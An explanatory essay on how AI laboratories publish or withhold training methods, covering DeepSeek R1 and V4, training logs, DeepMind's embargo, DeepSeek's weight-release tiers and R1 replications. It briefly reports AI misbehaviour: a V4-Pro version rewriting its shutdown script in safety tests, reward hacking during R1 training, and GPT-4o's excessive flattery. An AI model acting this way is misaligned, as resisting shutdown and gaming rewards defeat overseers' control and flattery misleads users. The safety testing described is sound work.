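*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper in September 2025. Its supplement, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), repeats the account of the two methods almost word for word and adds another failure. DeepSeek had first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, but neither improved meaningfully on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, and both began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. DeepSeek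 succeeded with models of 32 billion weights or more, and advised others to use large models.

But the same supplement describes a 7-billion-weight model on which the method worked. After about 10,000 training steps, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2-Math solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. Size alone therefore can't explain the earlier failures. Qwen2-Math was already specialised for mathematics, which may have made the difference.

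The supplement also has a graph of reward hacking. DeepSeek had trained a reward model to judge how helpful an answer was. Over about 700 steps of training with it, the language model's reward rose while its performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used rewards of this kind only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final reinforcement-learning stage.

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that the supplement was also the first document to reveal R1's training cost, $294,000 on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model. The $294,000 covers the R1-Zero prototype, the creation of training data and R1 itself. The breakdown has no entry for the failed methods or the small-model experiments, so readers still can't tell what the failures cost.

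### Logs of unstable training

A method can also fail in the middle of a long training run. In 2022, Meta published an unusually full record of such failures with OPT-175B, a model about the size of GPT-3. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced the release of all the development notes, including the engineers' daily logbook, to make it easier for other researchers to build on the work. *OPT-175B*, an online reference page, puts the logbook at 114 pages and estimates that training ran for only 52% to 59% of the two-month period.

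*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts on a cluster of 992 chips and the replacement of more than 100 machines. The loss also spiked at times, and the team usually recovered by going back to an earlier saved copy of the model and lowering the learning rate. The team also tried a simpler optimizer, but switched back when progress soon stalled. Resetting the factor that keeps small numbers from vanishing in 16-bit arithmetic rescued only some runs.

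Marin, an open laboratory that trains on Google's TPUs, now keeps similar records. It described the write-up of its first model, which has 8 billion weights, as "mistakes included". In 2025 it scaled the recipe up to 32 billion weights, and Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) summarises what happened. Marin's full retrospective gives the training step at which each problem appeared and links to the data from each run.

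The larger model's loss spiked much more often than the smaller one's. The team limited the size of adjustments to the weights in two different ways, then began skipping suspicious adjustments. These measures made the spikes milder but didn't stop them. After 80,000 steps, the team rebuilt the optimizer's internal records, which helped for a few thousand steps. It then switched to Muon, the optimizer that DeepSeek used for V4, but the loss soon began to climb. The team finally stopped the spikes by adding QK-Norm, a change to the architecture that rescales queries and keys before the model compares them. The model recovered the lost progress within about 10 billion tokens.

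Marin then made two mistakes with its data. A set of mathematics texts contained questions from GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, yet the model scored about 22 points lower on GSM8K than the weakest comparable model. It had apparently learned the questions in one format and did poorly when they appeared in the usual one. The program that shuffled the training data also left related documents close together. Marin fixed both problems and repeated the final stage, discarding about 1.07 trillion tokens of training. The discarded training used about half as much computation as OPT-175B's entire training run, assuming six operations per weight per token.

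*DeepSeek-V4* describes similar trouble much more briefly. Going back to an earlier copy of the model stopped the spikes only temporarily. The spikes always coincided with extreme values in the layers that contain the experts, and the mechanism that assigns tokens to experts seemed to make them worse.

Two fixes worked. The first, Anticipatory Routing, uses slightly older weights to choose the experts for each token, while the rest of the network uses the current ones. This makes training about 20% slower, so a detector switches it on only after a spike and later switches it off. The second limits the numbers inside each expert, where the SwiGLU function multiplies two quantities. DeepSeek kept one between −10 and 10 and capped the other at 10. It credits this idea to OpenAI.

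DeepSeek says that it can't fully explain in theory why either fix works and that it published them so that others could investigate. The report doesn't give the age of the older weights, the number of spikes or the amount of training lost. A rival could try both fixes but would have to find its own suitable delay.

### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic report

OpenAI gave a partial account of this kind in April 2025, when its staff publicly discussed training GPT-4.5. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a rare bug in a routine that adds up numbers silently produced wrong results and took a lot of work to find. The account is useful to engineers, but it describes faulty software rather than methods that OpenAI tried and rejected.

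Google's Gemini 2.5 report states that about 4.5% of the computed training steps were replays or rollbacks that engineers used to debug the model, but it doesn't list the underlying problems as Marin does. The review of lying and reward hacking in Anthropic's recent system card describes faults in a model's behaviour but says less about which training methods the company abandoned.

Post-mortems of public incidents should be counted separately because users had already noticed the fault. Two detailed ones appeared in 2025. In May, OpenAI explained that an update to GPT-4o had made ChatGPT excessively flattering because a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the other rewards. In September, Anthropic described three bugs that had made Claude's answers worse. These bugs were in the systems that run the finished model, so only OpenAI's post-mortem concerned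 a training decision.

Other failures are known only from rumour. *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, a May 2026 post on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, passes on secondhand explanations for problems with Meta's Llama 4, Google's Gemini 2 Pro and the original GPT-4. For GPT-4, the explanation is that OpenAI added up many small numbers in a 16-bit format. In that format, adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048, so the total stops growing and long sums come out far too low. The bug is plausible, but readers can't check whether it happened.

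### When a failure does not carry over

The worked example assumed that a test always gives the right answer. In practice a good method can fail because of a bug, a poor setting or an unsuitable model, and duplicated work helps guard against such mistakes. Suppose a test misses the working method one time in five. Four laboratories that divide the list and never repeat a test will overlook the method 20% of the time. If they each search the list separately and their errors are independent, all four will overlook it only 0.16% of the time.

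Sharing still takes fewer runs if the laboratories don't treat failures as final. They need 17 on average if they go through the whole list again whenever they find nothing, compared with 62 if each repeats its own search in secret. But a well-known failure may stop people from trying again.

When DeepSeek compared GRPO with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO did considerably worse on mathematics problems with one setting at 0.95, the default in most open-source programs. It almost caught up when DeepSeek changed the setting to 1.0. A laboratory that tested only the default could have published an honest but misleading report that PPO doesn't work.

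Muon has a similarly mixed record, having worked for DeepSeek but not for Marin. AI Council's *Model Systems*, the abstract of a conference talk on the 400-billion-weight model Trinity Large, mentions that something broke when the developers first tried Muon at scale.

Later work has also revived tree search, one of the two methods that DeepSeek rejected for R1. *DeepSearch* (2025) built it into the reinforcement learning of a 1.5-billion-weight model and raised the model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks. It credited individual steps according to final answers that a computer could check, which avoids some of the difficulty DeepSeek had with its value model. But R1 has 671 billion weights, so the result doesn't show that DeepSeek was wrong to abandon search at that scale.

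The evidence on process reward models is less direct. In November 2025 DeepSeek itself released DeepSeekMath-V2, a model trained to write mathematical proofs using rewards from a second model that judged the reasoning. The second model graded whole proofs, not single steps, so DeepSeek could use judgments of the reasoning in training without having to define a step.

Readers can judge whether a failure applies to them only if the report includes enough detail. Marin reported that its Muon run kept a learning-rate schedule designed for another optimizer and that Muon probably needed more tuning, so another team can see what to change. DeepSeek didn't give the model size or number of training steps for its tree-search experiments, so a team that wants to try again can't tell how much its own attempt would differ.

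## How laboratories decide what to publish

People at every laboratory choose how much to write about each new result, as DeepSeek's researchers did with their tree-search experiments. A university researcher who finds a better training method can usually post a paper within days, but at a company, colleagues whose job is partly to protect the company's products must approve the paper first.

### Where a result can stop

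Laboratories never write up many of their results. A good paper needs careful comparisons with older methods, and these take computing and staff time that could go into the next model. At Google DeepMind, teams working on commercial Gemini products get more resources than research teams, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

If the researcher does write a paper, managers review it. They can approve it, refuse it, ask for cuts or hold it until the result has lost some of its commercial value. Each additional approval required lowers the odds of publication. If three reviewers each approve 80% of papers and judge independently, about 51% get through. Real reviewers probably agree more often than independent reviewers would, so more papers would pass. But researchers also learn which subjects have no chance of approval and stop submitting papers on them, and a count of refusals would miss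 those papers.

OpenAI told readers what it was leaving out of its GPT-4 report. A company can also drop a paragraph from a paper without mentioning it, which is harder for readers to notice.

Academic peer review comes next, and it can take months or years. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, said that many AI companies therefore announce their work in blog posts and technical reports. This saves time, but nobody outside the company checks the work before it appears. A peer-reviewed version can also disclose more than the original, as that of DeepSeek's R1 paper did.

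A model's weights follow a separate path, as GPT-2's did, and DeepSeek now has formal rules for releasing them.

### Google DeepMind's embargo

Google DeepMind's publication rules became public because its scientists complained about them. On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had made it harder to publish research. It cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind was now holding back "strategic" papers about generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) for six months. Authors also needed several approvals, according to a summary of the story, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

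DeepMind was most reluctant to release papers that would give competitors a useful technique or show Gemini doing worse than a rival model. ITdaily reports that DeepMind refused to release some of these papers. Researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, apparently to avoid looking hostile, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

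DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed. It said that it remained committed to publishing and that its teams could still contribute to the wider research community under the updated rules. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that the changes would help researchers, who had grown frustrated at working on papers that DeepMind would never approve. The newspaper also reported a denial that DeepMind blocked papers on security flaws. According to the denial, DeepMind published such papers after giving the affected company a chance to fix the problem.

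The two sides agree that DeepMind tightened its publication rules but disagree about papers on rivals' flaws. Nobody has published how many papers DeepMind delayed or refused. The scientists were anonymous and some had left the company, so their examples may not be typical. Later articles about the embargo mostly repeat the Financial Times story, so they add little independent confirmation.

A six-month embargo could protect a method for about as long as a leading laboratory's whole advantage lasts, since DeepSeek estimated that V4 trailed the frontier by three to six months on reasoning tests. An embargo still does less damage to public knowledge than refusing to publish. OpenAI's mistaken advice about model size stood for two years before DeepMind corrected it. A six-month embargo on the correction would have extended that to two and a half years, whereas a refusal would have left every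 other laboratory to find the error for itself.

Embargo delays also add up when laboratories build on one another's papers. Suppose three results each take a year of work, and each depends on the one before. The third paper comes out after three years if laboratories publish immediately, and after four and a half if they embargo each paper for six months.

Refusing to publish unfavourable comparisons makes a laboratory's models look better against rivals than they are. If DeepMind's researchers compare Gemini with rivals in ten papers, Gemini wins in five and the company releases only those five, Gemini will win in every paper that readers see. Readers can't correct for this unless they know how many comparisons the company held back.

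Some people in the industry think that rules like DeepMind's slow down progress. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian startup Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing a project as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. But the reported embargo concerned strategic papers on generative AI, and AlphaFold predicts protein structures. The 2017 transformer paper is a better example. A current DeepMind researcher could not imagine the company releasing it now, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. A journalist wrote in Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* that companies across the industry slow the exchange of ideas by keeping research private. These are informed opinions, and none includes a measurement of the effect.

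### Reasons for withholding

OpenAI's GPT-4 report gave competition and safety as reasons for secrecy without saying which mattered more. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, told The Verge in March 2023 that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, but that he expected this to change. He said that GPT-4 had taken almost the whole company a very long time to develop and that many other companies wanted to do the same thing. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly in its early years, because AI would eventually become too powerful to give away.

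Patents do little to protect AI companies that publish their research. Nur Ahmed, who studies AI at the University of Arkansas, told 许 that a drug company can publish a finding and still have patent protection, whereas an AI company often gains little by disclosing a technical advance. One likely reason is that infringement is hard to detect. A chemist can analyse a rival's pill, but a finished language model reveals little about how its developers trained it.

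Companies may also withhold their data sources because they fear lawsuits, which a list of sources would make easier to bring. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Laboratories rarely give this as their reason. When The Verge asked Sutskever about training data, he said that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of weights. DeepSeek publishes its optimizer constants but not the names of its data sources, which suggests that data is a special case. The omission could reflect legal caution or the commercial value of a good data mixture.

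In March 2023, Anthropic said in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". In early 2024 it cited competition instead. The two reasons are compatible, but they would sometimes lead to different decisions. A company worried about the pace of progress would be more reluctant than one worried only about competition to publish a method its rivals already had, or to license one to them.

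Anthropic's practice still fits the 2023 statement, since its recent system cards contain almost nothing about architecture or training methods. It also still says it worries about speed. According to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 30 November 2026 considering a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Anthropic had also postponed pre-training its next model from November to January to allow more time for safety work. Neither step concerns publication, so they show only that Anthropic still worries about speed, not that this is why it keeps its methods secret.

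Secrecy can also slow other laboratories while Anthropic keeps using its own discoveries to improve Claude. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that both published and secret research could speed up the development of models that cause serious social and safety problems.

### Reasons for publishing

Researchers want credit for their work, and they usually get it by publishing papers. One scientist told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was "a career killer", and ITdaily reports that some researchers left DeepMind directly because they could not publish. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that engineers find it rewarding when others follow their work, that DeepSeek loses little by publishing, and that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage.

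Researchers at Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 people at ten companies, think that stricter publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to recruits. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. Its share of such hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki's figures appear in Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026).

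But many of the people who left DeepMind went to companies that reveal no more than Google about how they build their best models. In the year before the report, 25% of those who left joined Anthropic and 14% joined OpenAI. Anthropic hired 22 people for each one it lost in 2025. Current and former DeepMind staff gave Nolan other explanations for the departures, including higher pay elsewhere, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Freedom to publish may matter more to the research-minded staff who leave to start their own companies. For the rest, money and the chance to work on the strongest models seem to outweigh it.

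Publishing can also help a company sell other products. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in a 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue because the company did not make its money by selling access to models. Nvidia benefits more directly, since every company that trains or runs a model needs chips, and it has released its Nemotron models along with much of their training data. A cloud provider can rent out computers to people who run a free model. Google sells cloud services and makes its own chips, but it also sells access to Gemini, so it has reasons both to share its methods and to protect them.

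DeepSeek also argues publicly for openness. In a document about how its models work, it says it wants to make the technology more widely available. In its December 2026 policy, it argues that downloadable weights speed up academic research, help the economy and let outsiders inspect a model's behaviour. Organisations can run the model on their own computers and keep their data there. DeepSeek adds that open models can supplement closed ones with defences that users adapt to their own needs, making society less dependent on any single point of failure. This last point is an argument against leaving the technology to a few companies. All of these benefits come from releasing weights, and most would remain if DeepSeek stopped explaining how it trains its models.

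### DeepSeek's rules for releasing weights

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its release policy. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), DeepSeek first tests a model in four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. In each area it asks what the model can do, whether the model tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

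DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model online and whether to release its weights. When it offers a model online, it can filter requests and answers. People who download the weights don't get those filters, and DeepSeek has little control over what they do with the model, so it tests every candidate for open release without the filters.

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a safety organisation, to test a version of V4-Pro. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% of tests with them. Testing only the filtered online service would have made the downloadable model look much safer than it was.

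DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight models and with leading closed models, and uses the comparison to place it in one of three tiers.

| Tier | The model's position in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it releases the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above that model, but below the frontier group | Analysis against red lines, strict safeguards and approval by the ethics committee |
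| L3 | Level with or above the frontier group | Analysis against red lines, committee approval and a documented safety margin |

A red line marks a level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept. At L3, DeepSeek must show that the risk remaining after safeguards is far enough below that line, and record the margin internally. At L2, it prioritizes safeguards that still work after people download the model, and considers releasing the model in stages. For each danger it identifies, DeepSeek records how severe and how likely the harm is, how uncertain the estimate is, and how much the release would add to existing risk, both alone and together with other releases. DeepSeek does not go ahead with a release if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

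The tiers apply to each risk area separately, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), so a model could be L1 for biological risks and L3 for cyberattacks. Since DeepSeek can't release only the harmless part of the weights, the strictest tier presumably applies to the whole model.

The boundaries between tiers move as other laboratories release models. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability and the best closed models score 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 70 is in L2. If another company then releases the weights of a model that scores 75, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 without becoming any safer. This makes some sense, because an attacker could already download the stronger model. But if several companies used such a rule, each release would make the next one easier to justify. The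 red lines could prevent this if they stayed fixed, but DeepSeek doesn't have to analyse an L1 model against them.

DeepSeek may rarely need L3, the strictest tier. If its models trail the frontier on dangerous abilities by as much as V4 did on reasoning, most will fall into L1 or L2. The L3 rules would matter most if DeepSeek caught up.

DeepSeek's own staff apply the policy. The ethics committee has at least seven members from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and invites outside experts when it thinks they are needed. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. 程 points out that nobody has settled how to quantify the safety margin.

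The tiers govern weights and online services, not research papers. DeepSeek promises a model card with every general-purpose release but a technical report only where it considers one appropriate. Together, these documents must cover the architecture, the number of weights, the general nature of the data, the safety results and the reasons for the release. The list of required contents doesn't mention learning rates, optimizer settings or failed experiments. DeepSeek could therefore comply with its policy and keep releasing weights while telling other laboratories much less about training than it did for V4. It could also withhold the weights of an L3 model and publish the full method.

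### How much companies publish

In a July 2026 preprint, John Ioannidis tried to measure how much private AI companies contribute to the scientific literature. In 2015 he had been the first to draw public attention to the lack of peer-reviewed research from Theranos, a blood-testing startup that later proved fraudulent, and he wondered whether AI startups followed the same pattern.

许 and his colleagues searched for papers from all 317 companies that had been worth more than $1 billion at some point between 1998 and 2025. They counted a paper if someone from the company was its first or corresponding author, since these positions usually indicate a large contribution. They found 2,077 papers, including 1,389 peer-reviewed papers and 688 preprints. More than half of the companies had none, so the rest averaged at least 13 each. Together, the companies produced only about one in a thousand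 of the AI papers published in 2025.

The top 5% of companies, about 16, received more than 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received almost 40%. Yet only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had five or more qualifying papers. Older papers have had more time to collect citations, so much of OpenAI's share probably comes from papers it published when it described its models in detail.

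The count is weaker evidence about frontier laboratories than it may seem. The study leaves out Google and Meta because they are publicly traded, although both have published a great deal of AI research. Many of the 317 companies build products on other companies' models and may have no new training methods to report. The study also excludes blog posts and technical reports. Ghosh thinks the choice between a journal and a blog matters less than whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for others to check its results and build on them. By that standard, a company with no papers could be more open than one with dozens.

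The papers that do appear have become more useful, and a 2026 study of five AI conferences found that their papers are better documented than they used to be. This is compatible with growing secrecy at the frontier, because conference organisers can ask authors to share code and fill in checklists about their experiments but have no influence over a paper that a company never submits.

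## Building on a published method: replication and reuse

A published method speeds up other laboratories only if they can get it to work. Reasoning models are the best-documented test of this. Meyer (2025), in *Reliable ‘reasoning’ AI agents may be just around the corner*, traces the recent series of these models to OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. OpenAI showed what o1 could do but not how it had trained the model. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well, and published its weights and a paper describing the method. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said DeepSeek had found ideas similar to those behind o1, according to *Open-R1*, a progress post Hugging Face published in early February.

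DeepSeek had already published GRPO, its reinforcement-learning algorithm, early in 2024, months before OpenAI released o1 in September. The four months between the releases of o1 and DeepSeek's R1 therefore don't measure how long DeepSeek took to work out o1's method.

### R1's recipe

DeepSeek began with V3-Base, the base model of DeepSeek-V3. It first trained a prototype, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer. A program compared each mathematical answer with the known solution and ran each piece of code against test cases. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for following the format, but none for the quality of its reasoning.

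GRPO turns these rewards into a training signal. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, 16 in R1's case, and each answer gets a score called its advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r_i is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, the other 12 earn 0, and all 16 follow the format, so that the format reward cancels out. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. On a harder question with only one correct answer, that answer's advantage would be 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

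The training program then adjusts the weights to increase

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − β·D.

Here ρ is an answer's new probability divided by its old one (most programs calculate this token by token). The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so a few lucky answers can't change the model too much in one update. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for moving. The older algorithm, PPO, estimates advantages using a second language model trained alongside the first. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation.

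In each training step, R1-Zero wrote 512 answers to 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. The answers also grew much longer as the model learned to check its work and try other approaches.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English within a single answer. DeepSeek therefore went back to V3-Base and trained R1 in four stages. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* also describes four stages. The *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, reports scores after each stage. AlpacaEval 2.0, in the table below, uses another model to judge how helpful the answers are.

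| Model | Training stage just completed | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of readable worked solutions | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning with checked answers and a reward for staying in one language | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 62.1 |
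| R1 | Reinforcement learning that also rewards helpfulness and harmlessness | 79.8 | 87.6 |

DeepSeek made much of this data with its own models. For the first stage, it kept R1-Zero's correct and readable answers, had V3 rewrite them, and had people check the results. For the third stage, it sampled several answers to each question and kept only the correct ones, leaving about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added 200,000 examples on writing, factual questions and other tasks. The four stages made R1 far more helpful than R1-Zero but only two points better on AIME, so a laboratory that wanted only mathematical ability could skip most of them.

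DeepSeek also fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 examples and released their weights. It did not release the examples.

### Reproducing R1 from its answers

Hugging Face started Open-R1 about a week after R1 came out, to rebuild the parts that DeepSeek had kept private. The project page, *Open R1*, lists three steps: reproduce the small distilled models, reproduce R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and then go from a base model to a finished one through several stages. The first step relies mainly on R1's weights, because anyone who can run R1 can train a smaller model on its answers, while the second relies on DeepSeek's paper.

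Many groups tried the first step, and *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) collects their results. The table also includes the model Hugging Face released in May 2025. All the models started from versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

| Project | Weights | Training examples | AIME 2024 | DeepSeek's model of that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-R1 | 32 billion | 79,000 | 73.0 | 72.6 |
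| AM | 32 billion | 1.4 million | 72.7 | 72.6 |
| OpenThoughts | 32 billion | 114,000 | 68.0 | 72.6 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 32 billion | 17,000 | 63.3 | 72.6 |
| S1k-1.1 | 32 billion | 1,000 | 56.7 | 72.6 |
| Open-R1, first dataset | 7 billion | 94,000 | 36.7 | 55.5 |
| OpenThoughts | 7 billion | 114,000 | 31.3 | 55.5 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 7 billion | 17,000 | 20.0 | 55.5 |
| Open-R1, May 2025 | 7 billion | 350,000 | 52.7 | 55.5 |

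Two projects matched DeepSeek using models with 32 billion weights, and at that size even 1,000 carefully chosen examples recovered much of the ability. The first attempts with 7 billion weights fell far short. DeepSeek had started from a 7-billion-weight model specialised for mathematics, whereas OpenThoughts and Bespoke-Stratos used a general one. This does not fully explain the gap, because Hugging Face's first attempt also started from a mathematics model. DeepSeek also had not published its fine-tuning settings, so each group had to choose its own learning rate, batch size and maximum length. By May, Hugging Face had gathered more examples, added science and programming, and started from a version of the model adapted to longer texts. Its score rose by 16 points, but it made these changes together, so it is unclear which mattered most.

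Whether Hugging Face's May model caught up with DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model on AIME depends on whose test results are used. Hugging Face's model scored 52.7, above the 51.3 and 50.8 that Hugging Face measured for DeepSeek's model in two comparisons but below the 55.5 that DeepSeek published. AIME has only 30 problems, so scores vary a lot between runs. DeepSeek averaged over 4 to 64 answers per question but did not give the number for each test. On MATH-500, which has more problems, Hugging Face's model scored 89.0 and DeepSeek's 93.5.

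Some of the scores on other tests may be too high. Zhang and colleagues found that only two of the projects they reviewed, Light-R1 and LIMO, reported properly removing test questions from their training data. Light-R1's developers found MATH-500 questions in several public datasets, including those of OpenThoughts and Open-R1.

### Reproducing the reinforcement learning

Reproducing R1-Zero is a better test of the paper because it doesn't require R1's answers. The cheapest attempt was TinyZero, in which Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a model with 3 billion weights for less than $30. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30*, the model learned to search for solutions and check its own work. But its only task was Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers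 to reach a target. TinyZero confirmed that the basic mechanism works in a small model, but didn't show that anything close to R1's general ability can be reproduced for $30.

A larger attempt, *DAPO* (2025), came on 17 March, eight weeks after R1. In it, researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek had scored 47 on AIME with its own method on the same base model, which gave the team a target. The team's first run, with plain GRPO, reached only 30. The team suspected that DeepSeek's paper had omitted critical details, and noted that others had run into similar trouble. It then added five changes, one at a time.

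| Change | Problem it addressed | AIME 2024 after the change |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | Sound reasoning earned a penalty for being long | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 | The model's answers became nearly identical | 38 |
| Penalise long answers gradually | A sudden penalty at the limit made rewards noisy | 41 |
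| Give every token equal influence | Tokens in long answers counted for less | 42 |
| Skip questions with all answers right or all wrong | These questions have zero advantage | 50 |

The final system beat DeepSeek's score by three points, or about one AIME problem, in half as many training steps. The team published its code and its 17,000 questions. It added the changes in a fixed order, so the eight-point gain after the last change doesn't show how much that change would have gained alone.

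Clipping shows how much one unpublished setting can matter. With ε at the usual 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to at most 1.2% in one update, while a token at 90% can rise to certainty. The model soon settles on the phrasing it already produces most often and stops exploring. The ByteDance team discovered this from its own failed runs. In May 2025 Zhang and colleagues still listed the training settings among the details that DeepSeek had not released. The revised text of *DeepSeek-R1* supplies many of them, including an ε of 10 for R1's first reinforcement-learning stage, which would let the 1% token rise to 11%. DeepSeek adds that a low ε hurts performance and a high one can make training unstable.

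DeepSeek also let R1-Zero write up to 32,768 tokens per answer, and later 65,536, compared with 20,480 in the ByteDance experiments. Longer limits cut off fewer answers, which may be why DeepSeek had less need for the ByteDance team's fixes. Two of those fixes concerned long answers and together added nine points, while the clipping change added two. But DeepSeek may have used different settings for its Qwen run, so the comparison is only suggestive.

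Other reproductions changed the algorithm. TinyZero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-weight model from the Chinese company StepFun, both used PPO instead of GRPO. All 15 outside reinforcement-learning projects in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues rewarded correct answers, but only some used GRPO. The most useful thing DeepSeek published may therefore have been the finding that automatically checked answers are enough to train a strong reasoning model. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University quoted in Scientific American, called R1 "quite influential" and thought almost all reinforcement learning on language models in 2025 might owe something to it.

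None of the 15 projects started from V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights. At least 13 started from Qwen models, some of which DeepSeek had already trained on R1's answers. The projects reproduced the method at a small scale rather than R1 itself. Hugging Face has announced completing only the first of Open-R1's three steps.

The teams replicating R1 also saved one another work. Hugging Face's programming library supported GRPO within two weeks of R1's release. Open-Reasoner-Zero took most of its 129,000 questions from the dataset Hugging Face published in February.

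### Muon and hyper-connections

R1's method was new to most laboratories, and they immediately tried it on existing models. Ideas about pre-training usually spread more slowly because a laboratory has to wait for its next large training run to use them.

In December 2024, Keller Jordan and colleagues published a blog post describing Muon, an optimizer they had used to train small models quickly. In February 2025, Moonshot AI, a laboratory in Beijing, reported that it had trained a 16-billion-weight model with Muon. To make it work at that scale, Moonshot added weight decay, which slightly shrinks the weights at every step to keep them from growing too large. It also rescaled the weight updates so that they were about equally strong in matrices of different shapes. Moonshot made another change, to stop the scores in the attention layers from growing out of control, for Kimi K2, a trillion-weight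 model it released in July 2025. DeepSeek used Muon for V4, released in April 2026, and *DeepSeek-V4* credits both Jordan's group and Moonshot.

Muon went from a blog post to a trillion-weight model in about seven months, and to DeepSeek's main model in 16 months. A direct competitor had already shown that Muon worked in a very large model and explained how, so DeepSeek did not have to find that out itself. DeepSeek still had to write an efficient version for its own training system, since Muon needs whole matrices that such systems normally split between chips.

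In September 2024, ByteDance researchers published hyper-connections, the scheme that lets DeepSeek's V4 carry several signals between layers. Before using it in a large model, DeepSeek had to stop the mixing of these signals from amplifying them. A signal amplified by 10% at each layer would be more than 300 times as strong after 61 layers.

DeepSeek published its fix in December 2025 and used it in V4 four months later, which gave competitors four months' notice of part of V4's architecture. The 15 months between ByteDance's paper and DeepSeek's are a better measure of how fast ideas move between laboratories than those four months, because in V4 DeepSeek was using its own idea and must have planned the design well before April.

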